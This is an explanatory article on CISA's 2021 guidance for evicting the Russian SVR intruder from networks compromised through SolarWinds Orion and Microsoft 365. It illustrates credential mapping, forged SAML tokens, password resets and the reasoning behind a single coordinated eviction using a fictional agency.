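# CISA's guidance on evicting the SolarWinds intruder from on-premises and Microsoft 365 networks

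## The SolarWinds and Microsoft 365 intrusions, and the order to evict

CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* gives twelve pages of instructions for removing the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) from government computer networks. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is part of the US Department of Homeland Security and leads the defense of civilian federal networks. It published the guidance on 14 May 2021 as AR21-134A. The SVR, which security companies track as UNC2452, Nobelium, Midnight Blizzard or APT29, had spent months inside the networks of several agencies. It had moved from their office systems into Microsoft 365, the cloud service that held their mail and documents.

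Eviction means ending all of an intruder's access, including every way back in that the intruder has prepared. Anything that gives continued access is a foothold. A foothold may be malware, a stolen password, a forged login token, a changed setting or an extra key attached to an application. Footholds other than malware cause much of the difficulty in eviction because they are not programs, so a virus scanner can't detect them.

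### From a software update to a few chosen networks

Orion is software from the Texas company SolarWinds for monitoring and managing the routers, servers and other devices on a network. It needs access to nearly everything on the network, and administrators commonly grant it. Anyone who controls an Orion server can therefore use its many privileged accounts on any system that accepts them. CISA's alert *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (AA20-352A), first issued on 17 December 2020, cites this access as the reason Orion was such a valuable target.

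The dates here come from *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The SVR got into SolarWinds' systems as early as January 2019 and first inserted test code into Orion. In February 2020 it added malicious code to a file that SolarWinds then unknowingly distributed in several Orion updates, which customers could download from late March to early June. The file carried the company's genuine digital signature, so customers who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

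SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a malicious update, and that the SVR compromised fewer than 100 of them. A National Security Council official cited by GAO said nine federal agencies were among the victims. The SVR chose which customers to pursue, and how it did so matters for what CISA later ordered.

After installation, the file stayed inactive for about two weeks. It then collected information about the system and made a first call, known as a beacon, to an address under the domain avsvmcloud.com that was different for each victim. To make this call, the infected server had to look up the address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, and the SVR controlled the answer. If a network interested the SVR, it could send back a record pointing to a second domain, which served as the command and control (C2) channel for sending orders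 to compromised machines. A beacon alone therefore proves only that the backdoor was present, while traffic to a second domain suggests that somebody used it.

The SVR tried to keep its C2 traffic inconspicuous. It often rented servers in the victim's country and changed addresses frequently, according to CISA, and the backdoor's messages imitated normal SolarWinds traffic. By 15 December 2020, a group of companies had pointed avsvmcloud.com at an address on Microsoft's blocklist. This stopped new uses of the backdoor but didn't help networks where the SVR had already switched to other channels.

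The SVR also got into networks without using Orion, and some of its victims did not run the software. CISA's investigators found cases in which the SVR had guessed passwords, tried common passwords against many accounts, or used poorly secured administrator credentials through remote-access services.

### How a network decides who may log in

The rest of the intrusion depended on how computers establish who a user is, which a fictional agency can illustrate. The Rivers Bureau has a few thousand staff, including Maria, a budget analyst. It has its own office network (the "on-premises" network) and keeps its mail and documents in Microsoft 365. Its Orion server uses an account with administrator rights on most of the bureau's machines.

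When Maria logs in each morning, Active Directory (AD) checks her password. AD is Microsoft's directory of an organization's accounts and computers, and it controls who may log in to what on the office network. It runs on servers called domain controllers.

The Kerberos protocol lets users reach printers and shared folders without retyping their passwords. A domain controller gives a user's computer a ticket, which the computer presents to obtain further tickets for each service. The controller encrypts the first ticket with the secret key of a built-in account, krbtgt, and accepts any ticket properly made with that key, since only domain controllers should have it. An intruder who copies the key can forge a ticket in any user's name, including the chief administrator's, and changing that user's password does not prevent this.

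Microsoft 365 runs outside the building and has its own directory, which Microsoft then called Azure Active Directory. The bureau's space in it, with its accounts, applications and settings, is its tenant. Like many organizations, the bureau uses federation, in which the cloud service accepts login statements from the organization's own server, instead of keeping a separate set of passwords in the cloud. That server runs Active Directory Federation Services (ADFS). It checks Maria against AD and then issues a SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) token, a short signed statement that the user is Maria and that she has passed the second login check on her phone. Microsoft 365 verifies the signature and never receives the password. The ADFS server signs tokens with the private key of its token-signing certificate, so that key does for the cloud roughly what the krbtgt key does for the office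 network.

Programs log in as well. The bureau has a records archiver, an application that copies messages from every mailbox into long-term storage. It logs in to the tenant as a service principal, an identity with its own permissions and its own key or certificate. No person takes part in the login, so it can't be confirmed with a code sent to a phone.

At the Rivers Bureau, the Orion server, AD, the ADFS server and the Microsoft 365 tenant accept one another's credentials, and control of one can give control of the others. Systems connected in this way lie within a single trust boundary.

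### From the office network into the mailboxes

Suppose the bureau installed a compromised Orion update in April 2020 and the SVR chose the bureau as a target. From the Orion server, the SVR uses Orion's account to reach the domain controllers and the ADFS server. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), a web page for affected organizations, describes two routes the SVR took from there into real cloud tenants.

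One method was to steal the token-signing certificate and forge SAML tokens, a technique nicknamed "Golden SAML". At the Rivers Bureau, the SVR writes a statement that this is Maria and that she has passed both login checks, then signs it with the stolen key. Microsoft 365 accepts the statement and opens her mailbox, so the SVR needs neither her password nor her phone. The ADFS server has no record of the login because it took no part in it.

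The SVR's other route was to change whose signatures the tenant accepted. It modified trusted domains or added new ones, which let it bring in its own identity provider. Logins can then take place outside any system the victim knows about, and the victim may not see them.

CISA observed the SVR adding keys and certificates to existing service principals to keep its access. At the bureau, the equivalent would be adding a second key to the records archiver. The SVR could then read mail through Microsoft's programming interface, as the archiver does every night, and leave little evidence, since some Microsoft 365 licenses did not log this kind of access. Its targets included the mailboxes of IT and incident-response staff, so the people who would have to plan its removal could not assume their own mail was private.

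Switching off the Orion server closes one of the SVR's ways in, but the stolen signing key and the archiver's second key still work from anywhere on the internet. A copied krbtgt key would also still work for an intruder with any remaining path into the office network. Even so, switching off Orion was the right first step, and CISA ordered it within hours. A full eviction order took another four months.

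### The orders, December 2020 to May 2021

A cybersecurity firm found the first evidence of the campaign in November 2020 and made it public in December. On 13 December CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 21-01*. It was the fifth such directive under powers that Congress granted in 2015, according to *Supply Chain Compromise*, a CISA page collecting the agency's material on the incident. Federal law requires civilian agencies to comply with these directives. The directives do not apply to national security systems or to systems that the Department of Defense or the intelligence community operates.

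Agencies first had to copy the memory or disks of their Orion servers for forensic study, but only if they had the skill to do it at once. All agencies then had to disconnect or power down Orion immediately and report back by noon the next day. CISA called disconnection "the only known mitigation measure currently available". It later found that the order had covered more versions of Orion than necessary.

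In the same document, CISA told agencies to find and remove the intruder's accounts and footholds. Only after that were they to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised, rebuild it and reset the credentials, including the krbtgt key. The directive therefore set a fixed order of work from the first day, but it gave no method for finding what to remove. Its required actions dealt with Windows machines and passwords and did not cover Microsoft 365.

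Three supplements followed. The first, on 18 December, narrowed the ban to five Orion releases that contained the backdoor. The second, on 30 December, ordered agencies still running other releases to update them by the end of the year. Both appear in CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* (2020). The third, on 6 January 2021, required every agency that had run a backdoored release to investigate its memory, disks, network traffic and cloud services. An agency that could neither do forensic work nor search for known traces of the intruder had to assume it had been breached and ask CISA to help find a contractor.

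The third supplement also tied an agency's duties to three categories of network, which CISA defines in the December alert:

- Category 1: the malicious file was never on the network, and the owner can show this forensically.
- Category 2: the file was there, but forensic work shows either no beacon or only the beacon to avsvmcloud.com, with nothing after it.
- Category 3: the network used an affected version, and there is evidence of further intruder activity, typically C2 traffic to a second domain or address.

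Category 3 also includes any network whose beacons suddenly stopped before 14 December 2020 without action by its defenders, presumably because the SVR might have switched to a different channel by then.

The Rivers Bureau finds in its stored traffic that its Orion server received the name of a second domain in May 2020 and then connected to it, which puts the bureau's network in Category 3. Its training college has a separate directory and its own copy of Orion, which only sent beacons, so the college is in Category 2. CISA defines a network here as all computers that have either a logical trust or any account credentials in common with Orion, so the two count as separate networks only because they share neither. If they shared even one administrator password, the college would be part of the bureau's Category 3 network.

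The categories sort networks by their use of Orion, so they don't reliably show whether the SVR is inside. An organization that never ran Orion cannot be in Category 3, but the SVR may still have access to its email. CISA warns such organizations not to assume they are safe, and recommends that anyone who finds related activity also use the eviction guidance.

In a notice of 23 December, CISA (2020) described an intruder with the "resources, patience, and expertise to resist eviction". In January 2021 it told Category 3 agencies to keep the affected Orion servers disconnected and to consult it before rebuilding them. On 9 March it published a single page of advice for executives, *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (CISA, 2021), which shares its main title with the web page. The advice asked them to judge how bad the compromise was, find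 the money and staff for an eviction in three phases, accept several days without an internet connection, and consider hiring outside specialists. The detailed steps, which were the hardest orders for Category 3 agencies, followed two months later.

On 15 April the White House attributed the intrusions to the SVR. A week later, CISA turned the plan into an order.

### Who had to do what, and by when

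That order was Supplemental Direction Version 4 to ED 21-01. It is dated 22 April 2021, and GAO uses that date too. Accounts of the episode often give 14 May instead, because CISA (2021) announced that day that it had "publicly issued" Version 4 together with the eviction guidance. Agencies therefore had roughly twelve weeks between the order and its deadline, rather than the nine counted from the public release. They may have had a little less working time, since in Version 4 CISA only promised the detailed instructions and was to send them directly to the agencies concerned.

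Those instructions have three phases. In pre-eviction, the agency works out which systems are in scope, looks for the intruder's activity and prepares the network. In eviction, it cuts the network off from the internet, removes the intruder from the on-premises systems and the cloud, and rebuilds what it has to. In post-eviction, it reports the remaining risk to its leaders, reconnects, and watches for signs that the removal failed. CISA insists that agencies follow the steps in order, and it lists what to do without explaining how.

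It is tempting to say that CISA ordered every Category 3 agency to carry out all three phases. It did not. The duty in CISA's text is conditional, and it applies to each affected network, including networks that a contractor hosts for the agency:

- Every agency with a Category 3 network had to complete the pre-eviction phase.
- An agency that found evidence of additional intruder activity in the course of that phase had to go on and complete the eviction and post-eviction phases.
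- An agency could depart from the instructions in any phase, but had to document and justify each deviation.

The deadline was noon Eastern time on Friday 16 July 2021. An agency that discovered further intruder activity later had 90 days from then. If it could not finish in time, it had to give CISA a detailed plan with a completion date for the remaining work. The department's chief information officer, or someone of equivalent rank, had to attest to the agency's status in a report.

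The traffic from May 2020 requires the Rivers Bureau to carry out only the pre-eviction phase. The investigators then find the second key on the records archiver, which nobody at the bureau can account for, and the other two phases become compulsory. If they had missed the key, the bureau could have reported that pre-eviction was complete and stopped there, and it would have been in full compliance even though the SVR was still reading its mail.

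That possibility is hard to reconcile with the guidance, where CISA states that every step is necessary to evict the SVR fully from a Category 3 network. The two positions are compatible only if a search that turns up nothing new is good evidence that nothing is left to remove. CISA's decision about where to draw the line is understandable given what it was asking of agencies in the second phase, but it relies heavily on the quality of the search. GAO found that by August 2021, four agencies had reported completing pre-eviction and had either finished or planned the eviction steps, with deviations. Another four had reported completing only pre-eviction and, based on their own reports, did not have to do anything further.

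CISA's guidance was never compulsory for organizations outside the civilian federal government, but CISA encouraged state and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure and private companies to apply it as they saw fit. The federal duty has since ended. Smith (2026), in *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*, reported on 12 January 2026 that CISA had closed ED 21-01. CISA explained in its announcement, reprinted in HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* (2026), that the directive had achieved its objectives, that its requirements no longer fit the current risk, and that changes in practice had made it obsolete.

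## Finding the footholds before acting

An agency's findings in the pre-eviction phase determined what, if anything, it had to remove later. Part of this work is enumeration, which here means listing everything the intruder could have taken, with or without any sign of theft. For example, CISA tells agencies to "enumerate and investigate any credentials stored or used on the SolarWinds server". The rest is detection, in which investigators look for traces of the intruder's actions.

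At the Rivers Bureau, the investigators put the password to Orion's database on the list because the Orion server stored it, even if every recorded use looks ordinary. The second key on the records archiver was never on that server, so they learn of it only by examining the archiver.

### Planning where the intruder cannot read

The SVR had targeted responders' mailboxes, so it might have read any search plans an agency discussed by email. CISA therefore puts one rule ahead of all the steps. Category 3 organizations should use out-of-band communication, meaning channels the intruder cannot read, for every message and document about the response. Microsoft's *Recovering from systemic identity compromise* gives the same advice more generally, saying that an organization in this position must assume all of its communication is affected.

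Microsoft's *Advice for incident responders on recovery from systemic identity compromise* (2020), which CISA cites, describes how responders can communicate outside the compromised network. They can hold the first conversations over ordinary phone lines, conference bridges unconnected to the organization's systems, or end-to-end encrypted messaging. For shared documents, many customers create a new Office 365 tenant separate from the old one, with accounts only for people who need them. Microsoft recommends staying on these channels until the investigation gives assurance that the intruder is gone, partly to keep the element of surprise.

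The Rivers Bureau gives six people new laptops and accounts in a separate tenant. They can't abandon the old mail system, because a sudden silence among the IT staff would be noticeable too. In its December alert, CISA asks for a plan that covers what "normal business" may continue on the suspect network, whom to call for decisions, and how to deal with outsiders and the press. The six keep answering routine requests on the old mail system but never mention the investigation there.

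### The six steps

An agency starts by identifying its trust boundary. It lists its Active Directory domains and forests (groups of domains that trust one another) and the links between them. It then lists its identity providers, which issue login credentials for other services, and everything that accepts those credentials.

This step can add systems that people may not think of as part of the office network. CISA names travel and timecard systems among the services that commonly accept SAML tokens. If the bureau books travel through such a site, anyone with the stolen signing key can log in there as any employee, so the site belongs inside the boundary.

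Step 2 is to investigate the accounts associated with the Orion server and trace the credentials on it. This is the most laborious enumeration in the guidance, and an example follows.

In step 3, the agency looks for SAML abuse. A forged token carries a valid signature, so checking signatures won't expose it. But the ADFS server never issued the token, so the server has no record of it. CISA's *SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), a table of the intruder's known techniques and the traces they leave, therefore recommends searching for cloud logins that have no matching on-premises records. The December alert adds some smaller signs. Most organizations issue tokens that last an hour, so one that lasts 24 hours is suspicious, as is a token with identical times of issue and use.

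Microsoft suggests a quicker check: searching for logins where the cloud service accepted a claim in the token that the user had passed multifactor authentication. It warns that this may be a weak signal if the ADFS server normally includes such a claim. The bureau's server does, so its investigators have to compare the two sets of records, which they can do only for the period when the bureau kept both.

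Step 4 is to scope the intrusion by searching for the techniques in CISA's table. For example, the SVR ran AdFind, a tool for querying Active Directory, under names such as csrss.exe, the name of a Windows component, so investigators can look for programs whose commands don't fit their names. The agency also audits every network device that Orion managed, including any stored configuration that the device could load at startup, because a malicious change there might take effect only after a restart. Finally, it increases logging on its computers, starting with the most valuable machines and accounts.

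In step 5, the agency prepares by removing every firewall rule it can't justify and letting fewer machines reach the internet directly. Domain controllers should never be able to browse it. All machines have to use the agency's own DNS servers, and firewalls on individual computers limit traffic between machines. CISA also wants computers left on as long as possible during the eviction phase so that changes to Active Directory reach them. This was difficult in 2021 because many staff were working from home. CISA suggests that machines that connect only occasionally be confined to a small separate network until they receive the updates.

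In the last step, the agency records how its on-premises accounts correspond to its cloud accounts, because it will need that information to cut the link between them and restore it later. It runs an audit tool such as Sparrow and checks whether each privileged account and application has the rights and credentials it should have. It also reviews outside cloud providers whose accounts can act inside its tenant. The Rivers Bureau finds the archiver's second key during this step.

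### Following the credentials from one server

For step 2, CISA suggests a "transitive mapping" of every potentially compromised credential to the systems it accessed. "Transitive" means that investigators repeat the mapping from each system they reach. In each round, they apply the rule from CISA's eviction-phase instructions that credentials seen on a compromised machine are at risk and any system those accounts then accessed counts as compromised.

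*Hopper* (2021), a paper on detecting intruders' movement through networks, observes that attackers often go from machine to machine to collect new credentials, which give them access to machines they could not reach from their first foothold.

Suppose the Rivers Bureau has 3,500 computers and network devices (the numbers here are invented). Investigators find four credentials on the Orion server: Orion's administrator account, the password to its database, a password shared by the bureau's routers and switches, and the personal administrator account of the engineer who installed Orion. Login records show that these four were used to access 200 other systems.

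The investigators find 45 more credentials on those 200 systems. One belongs to the help desk, whose staff use it to repair employees' computers and left it logged in on a file server. The 45 credentials give access to another 900 systems, which hold the credentials of 950 employees. But most employees log in only to their own computer, so the third round adds just 60 systems.

Orion's account had logged in to the domain controllers in the first round, but the investigators have not yet considered what those machines store. A domain controller holds the password data for every account in the directory, so the second round covers every account and every machine in the domain.

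| Round | New credentials | New systems | Total, ignoring what the domain controllers store | Total, including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 201 | 201 |
| 2 | 45 | 900 | 1,101 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 950 | 60 | 1,161 | 3,500 |

The ADFS server was also among the first 200 systems. Its signing key can be used to access the Microsoft 365 tenant, so two rounds starting from one server are enough to put the bureau's entire trust boundary in doubt.

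Chen, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement*, express a similar procedure mathematically. Let $r_t$ be a list with one entry for each machine, which is 1 if the intruder has reached that machine after $t$ rounds and 0 otherwise. Let $B$ be a matrix whose entry for machines $i$ and $j$ is the number of user accounts that can log in to both. The next round is then

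$$r_{t+1} = T(r_t + B r_t)$$

where $T$ reduces any value above 1 to 1. The product $B r_t$ counts the accounts that each machine shares with machines already on the list, and one shared account is enough to add a machine. Repeating the calculation until the list stops changing gives every machine that the intruder could reach through user accounts.

Chen and colleagues' approach is more pessimistic than CISA's mapping because it counts every login that an account's permissions allow, whereas CISA asks which systems the credentials actually accessed. Orion's account has administrator rights on most of the bureau's machines, so a map based on permissions would include most of them after one round, even though only 200 systems appear in the login records.

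Login records produce a shorter list, but it is only reliable if they cover the whole intrusion. The January 2021 supplement in CISA's *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise* required agencies that ran Orion to keep its logs for at least 180 days. An agency that began pre-eviction in late April 2021 with only 180 days of records would have had none from before late October 2020, months after customers had installed the malicious updates. With a gap like that, it is safer to rely on permissions instead.

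Some evidence suggests that the set does not always grow this fast. In *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, Powell (2019) studied a real Windows network of 3,791 systems and linked one system to another if a local administrator account on the first could also administer the second. An intruder starting from one system could reach just under three others this way on average, and from hundreds of systems could reach none.

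Powell warns that the figures are specific to one network, and they are a poor guide to an intrusion through Orion. They exclude the credentials of logged-in users, which Powell identifies as the main source of highly privileged network accounts and analyzes separately. They are also averages over all starting points, and a monitoring server with privileged accounts on most of the network is close to the worst place for an intrusion to begin.

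### What the search can miss

CISA tells agencies to search for footholds before removing them, but it doesn't claim that the search will find them all. It based its table on what incident responders had observed by March 2021, and it warns that the table isn't exhaustive and that some techniques may not have been identified. In the December alert, CISA says the SVR likely had methods that nobody had discovered. It also describes most of the known indicators, such as addresses and file fingerprints, as "of limited utility" except for quick triage.

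CISA tells agencies to start by searching for the techniques in the table that offer the most value for the effort. For techniques that their security tools don't cover, agencies can make "risk-based decisions" about what to do. This is sensible for an agency with limited staff, but it leaves known gaps in addition to the unknown ones.

The SVR also removed many of its traces. According to CISA, it temporarily replaced legitimate programs with its own, ran them and restored the originals, and it did the same with scheduled tasks. It often deleted its tools, including custom backdoors, once it had remote access, and it changed the dates on backdoor files to match those of genuine Windows files. One way it ran programs on other machines was through Windows Management Instrumentation, which investigators can detect only while it is being used. Investigators searching a network in the spring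 of 2021 could not recover activity that had not been recorded the previous summer.

Stolen credentials raise a different difficulty because, as CISA notes, access to a network with widespread credential theft will often look like standard user activity. *Hopper* describes a system that looks for chains of logins in which someone switches to new credentials and reaches a machine they could not open before. When the SVR uses Orion's account to log in from the Orion server to a domain controller, it neither switches credentials nor gains new access, and Orion may make the same connection every day.

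Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the SVR has 20 footholds at the Rivers Bureau and the investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If they have a 99% chance of finding each foothold, their chance of finding them all rises to about 82%. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, they would need about a 99.7% chance of finding each one.

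Misses are probably not independent, because they tend to have common causes. Microsoft notes that some cloud logs exist only if the customer has configured them, so if the bureau never turned one on, it may miss every foothold that only that log would reveal. An unknown technique would also hide every foothold that depends on it. Discoveries can be connected too, since an odd key on one application gives investigators a reason to check all the other applications.

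Suppose instead that the 20 footholds fall into four groups of five, and that investigators have a 95% chance of finding each group in full and otherwise miss all of it. The chance of finding everything rises from 36% to 81%. The average number missed is still one, but a failed search now leaves at least five footholds of the same kind, which means the agency is unaware of an entire method. The 95% is a guess, because an agency can't measure its own success rate without knowing what it missed.

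### When to presume the worst

CISA addresses some of this uncertainty by telling agencies what to assume when they lack evidence. A Category 3 agency that cannot confirm that all of its credential activity is benign should proceed as if the highest-level administrator credential on the Orion server has been compromised. At the Rivers Bureau, that credential is Orion's own account, which can administer the domain controllers.

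If the intruder has compromised administrator credentials, or an organization has found SAML abuse, CISA warns that dealing with individual machines or accounts will probably not remove the intruder. Organizations should then consider the entire identity trust boundary compromised. Recovering from a total compromise requires fully rebuilding identity and trust services, the systems that decide who may log in. Because the SVR is so capable, CISA calls a full rebuild of the environment the safest action in many cases, and says many organizations may need outside help.

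It is unclear how these two instructions fit together, because CISA does not specify whether a presumed theft of administrator credentials is enough for an agency to consider the whole boundary lost. If it is, a large share of Category 3 agencies would have had to treat their boundary as lost, since Orion servers usually hold highly privileged credentials and few organizations could vouch for every login over many months.

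That reading also fits poorly with Version 4. A presumption isn't evidence of further activity, so an agency could have been required to presume that its whole network was compromised but not to clean it up.

CISA's original directive ordered agencies to treat everything that Orion monitored as compromised. CISA replaced that order in January 2021. By May, it was asking agencies to assess computers individually, rebuilding any that the intruder had altered and possibly leaving alone those where the intruder had only read data. CISA gives no reason for the change in these documents, but Orion monitored so much of a typical network that the original order could have meant rebuilding nearly all of it.

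### Removing footholds that nobody found

Presuming that a credential is stolen is useful because an agency can cancel it without knowing who has it. If the Rivers Bureau resets only the passwords that its investigators know the SVR stole, any other stolen password will keep working. The incident-response company Mandiant warns about this in its guide *Step by step through enterprise password resets*. Resetting every password also cancels the ones whose theft left no trace.

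The eviction phase includes such a reset. CISA tells agencies to change the passwords of all Active Directory accounts, as well as those of local administrators, network devices and certain other systems. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of foothold, but CISA orders action on the whole class for only some of them:

| Kind of foothold | What CISA orders | Does it remove footholds nobody found? |
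|---|---|---|
| Stolen Active Directory passwords | Reset them all | Yes |
| Login tickets forged with the krbtgt key | Reset the key, twice | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 login tokens already in use | Revoke them all | Yes |
| Malware | Remove what the search discovered | Only on machines that the agency rebuilds |
| Login devices that the intruder registered | Audit them all and remove any that are suspicious or unaccounted for | Only if the audit exposes them |
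| Keys added to cloud applications | Review the applications and repair the compromised ones | Only if the review exposes them |

The archiver's second key is in the last row. Even if the bureau reset every password and revoked every login token, the SVR could still log in to the tenant with that key. To remove this kind of foothold without relying on the search, the bureau would have to replace the keys of all its applications, and each application would stop working until someone installed its new key.

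When responders act against whole classes of footholds at once, investigators need to list every kind of foothold rather than every individual one. That list is much shorter, but errors in it are more serious. Some kinds are easy to overlook. For instance, CISA reports that the SVR registered its own devices to receive copies of victims' mail. A password reset would not remove such a registration.

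Password resets can also fail to stop the kind of access they are meant to stop. CISA's *Reset User Account Passwords*, an entry in the agency's current collection of eviction measures, warns about intruders who abuse self-service password reset, which lets users choose a new password after confirming their identity by phone or personal email. If the SVR has listed its own phone number as Maria's, it can reset her password again the day after the bureau does. Microsoft therefore recommends checking that all users' contact information is correct.

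Even so, class-wide action greatly improves the odds in the earlier illustration. Suppose 14 of the bureau's 20 footholds are stolen passwords, forged tickets and login tokens, which the resets remove whether or not anyone has found them. The investigators then have to find only the other six. If they have an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the chance that no footholds remain rises from 36% to 74%. If they have a 99% chance, it rises from 82% to 94%.

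Achieving these gains makes work harder for people who have to work on the network. Mandiant says that resetting passwords across an organization is often the most complex task in a cleanup, especially for accounts that programs use. Microsoft (2024) says a mass reset may be the best option when an intruder has had extensive access to the systems that manage identity, but warns of significant disruption and a surge in help desk calls.

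In its 2020 advice, Microsoft states that an organization can regain control with high confidence even if its investigation is incomplete. Doing so significantly affects the business, and in Microsoft's experience most organizations choose instead to act on what the investigation found. Beyond removing what they had found, agencies that reached CISA's eviction phase had to reset every Active Directory password, including those investigators had no reason to suspect.

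## The argument for removing everything in one operation

When the Rivers Bureau's investigators find the second key on the records archiver, they can delete it within a minute. Under CISA's plan, they leave it in place until the eviction phase, which may be weeks away. The SVR keeps reading the bureau's mail until then.

An agency plans the removal as a single operation and carries it out over a few days, with its network disconnected from the internet. Some steps have to wait for others to finish, and CISA expects that discoveries along the way may add new tasks.

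The reasons for leaving a known intruder in place during the search are scattered across several documents. Put together, they amount to four claims:

- The intruder has several footholds.
- An intruder who keeps any one of them can use it to set up the others again.
- An intruder who notices a partial removal changes methods, which makes the remaining footholds harder to find.
- Waiting for the search to finish therefore costs less than an eviction that fails.

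If an intruder has several footholds and can rebuild from any of them, all of them have to be removed. That alone doesn't justify waiting, since investigators could remove each foothold on the day they found it. The case for waiting depends on whether the intruder would notice the first removals and on how much harm the delay would do, and both vary a great deal from one intruder to another.

### Mistakes that warn an intruder

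In September 2020, three months before the SolarWinds campaign became public, the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint advisory on investigating intrusions. CISA (2020) released it as AA20-245A, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published the same text as *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020). In a list of common mistakes, the authorities note that administrators who discover a compromise are often tempted to act immediately. Doing so can destroy evidence and alert the intruder, who may then hide its tracks or do something more damaging, such as setting off ransomware.

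One mistake is to block the intruder's servers too early. New servers are cheap, so the intruder moves to another address, and the defenders can no longer watch its traffic. Contacting those servers can also reveal the investigation. The authorities give looking up a domain name as one example. This is a danger with an intruder like the SVR, which controlled the answers to lookups under avsvmcloud.com.

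Another mistake is to reset passwords too early. The intruder probably has several passwords and may have access to the entire Active Directory. If the Rivers Bureau resets only the password of the engineer who installed Orion, the SVR can still log in with another account, create a new account, or forge a Kerberos ticket with the krbtgt key.

The authorities also warn against repairing machines before saving the contents of their memory, and against discussing the response on the affected network. They recommend keeping logs for at least a year, about twice the 180 days that CISA later required for Orion. Their last warning is against "whack-a-mole", in which defenders block an address without finding out which program was contacting it or how that program got there.

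Deleting the archiver's second key in the first week would make several of these mistakes at once. The SVR's next login with the key would fail, and the SVR would know that somebody had examined the archiver. It could then sign a SAML token in an administrator's name and add a key to a different application, perhaps one that the investigators had already checked. The investigators would also lose a source of information, because each login with the archiver's key shows them an address the SVR is using, which they can search for elsewhere.

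The five-nation advisory gives no cases or figures for its list of mistakes, so the list is best read as the shared judgment of five national agencies that handle many intrusions. The list also supports a narrower claim than the argument for one operation. The agencies ask responders to collect evidence and then choose mitigations that avoid tipping off the intruder, but they do not ask responders to postpone everything until the search is complete. They want known vulnerabilities in internet-facing devices patched immediately, starting with the one that let the intruder in.

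They also describe reducing the privileges of the affected accounts without closing them, for cases where it is important not to alert the intruder. The bureau could stop the archiver from opening the mailboxes of its director and its six responders. The SVR would then get errors for seven mailboxes out of a few thousand, which it might attribute to routine maintenance. The most sensitive mail would be safe while the search continued.

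### Removing footholds faster than the intruder can add them

Once the SVR notices the removals, the bureau's team can clear the network gradually only if it removes footholds faster than the SVR adds them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the SVR has 20 footholds and the team can remove four a day. If the SVR adds three a day and the team finds each new one immediately, the total falls by one a day and the work takes about 20 days. If the SVR can add four a day, the team never finishes.

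Once the network is disconnected, the intruder can't add anything to it, so the same team finishes in five days. CISA can therefore spread the removal over several days and many steps without giving the intruder an opening between them. Simultaneous removal would achieve the same thing, but no agency could reset thousands of passwords and rebuild its servers in an instant.

Disconnecting the office network doesn't give complete protection, because malware set to run on a schedule keeps running inside it. More importantly, the bureau's Microsoft 365 tenant is outside that network, so the archiver's second key still works. CISA places the cleaning of the tenant after most of the work on the office network. During those days the SVR could see that something was happening and add footholds in the cloud. Because the tenant is much less isolated than the office network, the agency has to rely more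 on speed and on checking its work there.

### How well the argument fits the SVR

The best supported of the four claims is that the SVR kept several footholds. CISA's investigators saw it steal signing keys, add its own identity providers and attach keys to applications, often in the same campaign. In the December 2020 directive, CISA told agencies to assume that "further persistence mechanisms" existed on the machines Orion monitored, even after removing every mechanism they could identify.

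The argument for removing everything in one operation does not hold for every network with the backdoor, and CISA's orders reflected this. In a Category 2 network, the malicious file had only sent its first beacons, so the SVR had only one foothold and had not used it. CISA let those agencies put Orion back into service once a thorough investigation had confirmed this and they had reported how they knew. They had to rebuild Orion and reset the accounts it used, but did not have to evict anyone from the rest of the network.

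Footholds differ in how much access they can restore, so the claim that any surviving one can restore the others is too strong as stated. With a copied krbtgt key and a path into the office network, the SVR can recreate whatever it has lost. Maria's password only lets it read a budget analyst's mail. The archiver's key opens every mailbox but doesn't by itself allow the SVR to create accounts. However, one of those mailboxes may contain an administrator's password, which the SVR could use to regain broader access.

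CISA's warning that piecemeal repair will probably fail applies only to stolen administrator credentials and SAML abuse, where an intruder can use one foothold to create others. In other cases, a missed foothold does less to undo the rest of the work, but it may still give the intruder what it wants. The SVR wanted mail, and if only the archiver's key survived the eviction, the SVR could still read mail and would have little need to regain its other access.

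Evidence that the SVR would notice a partial removal and adapt is mostly indirect. It read the mailboxes of incident-response staff, which suggests that it wanted to know what the defenders knew. It also changed servers frequently, but did so routinely and not necessarily in response to anyone. This evidence shows that the SVR could adapt, but not how often a partial removal has led it to do so.

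Secrecy was also less useful by the time the eviction order arrived. The SVR had known since December 2020 that the US government was looking for it, and the White House named it a week before Version 4. On 14 May, nine weeks before the deadline, CISA published the steps in order, so the SVR could read what each agency was going to do. The SVR still did not know which of its footholds the investigators had found or on what day an agency would disconnect, and agencies had good reason to keep both secret. However, with five months' warning, it had plenty of time to prepare footholds for the eviction, whether or not the Rivers Bureau deleted a key too soon.

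### Two ways of coming back

When an organization removes an intruder and later finds it inside again, the case supports finding everything before acting only if the intruder returned through a foothold that the defenders missed. The intruder may instead have broken in again, which can happen even after a complete eviction.

The SVR could realistically break into its victims' networks again. In the January 2021 supplement, CISA noted that the SVR had long, covert access to the process SolarWinds uses to build Orion. It presumably knew the code well and was in a strong position to find vulnerabilities unrelated to the backdoor, which would remain after the backdoor was removed. The National Security Agency had verified that the new version no longer contained the malicious code, but that could not rule out undiscovered flaws. CISA told agencies to weigh this risk before using Orion again.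 The SVR also guessed passwords, and could do so again at any time after an eviction.

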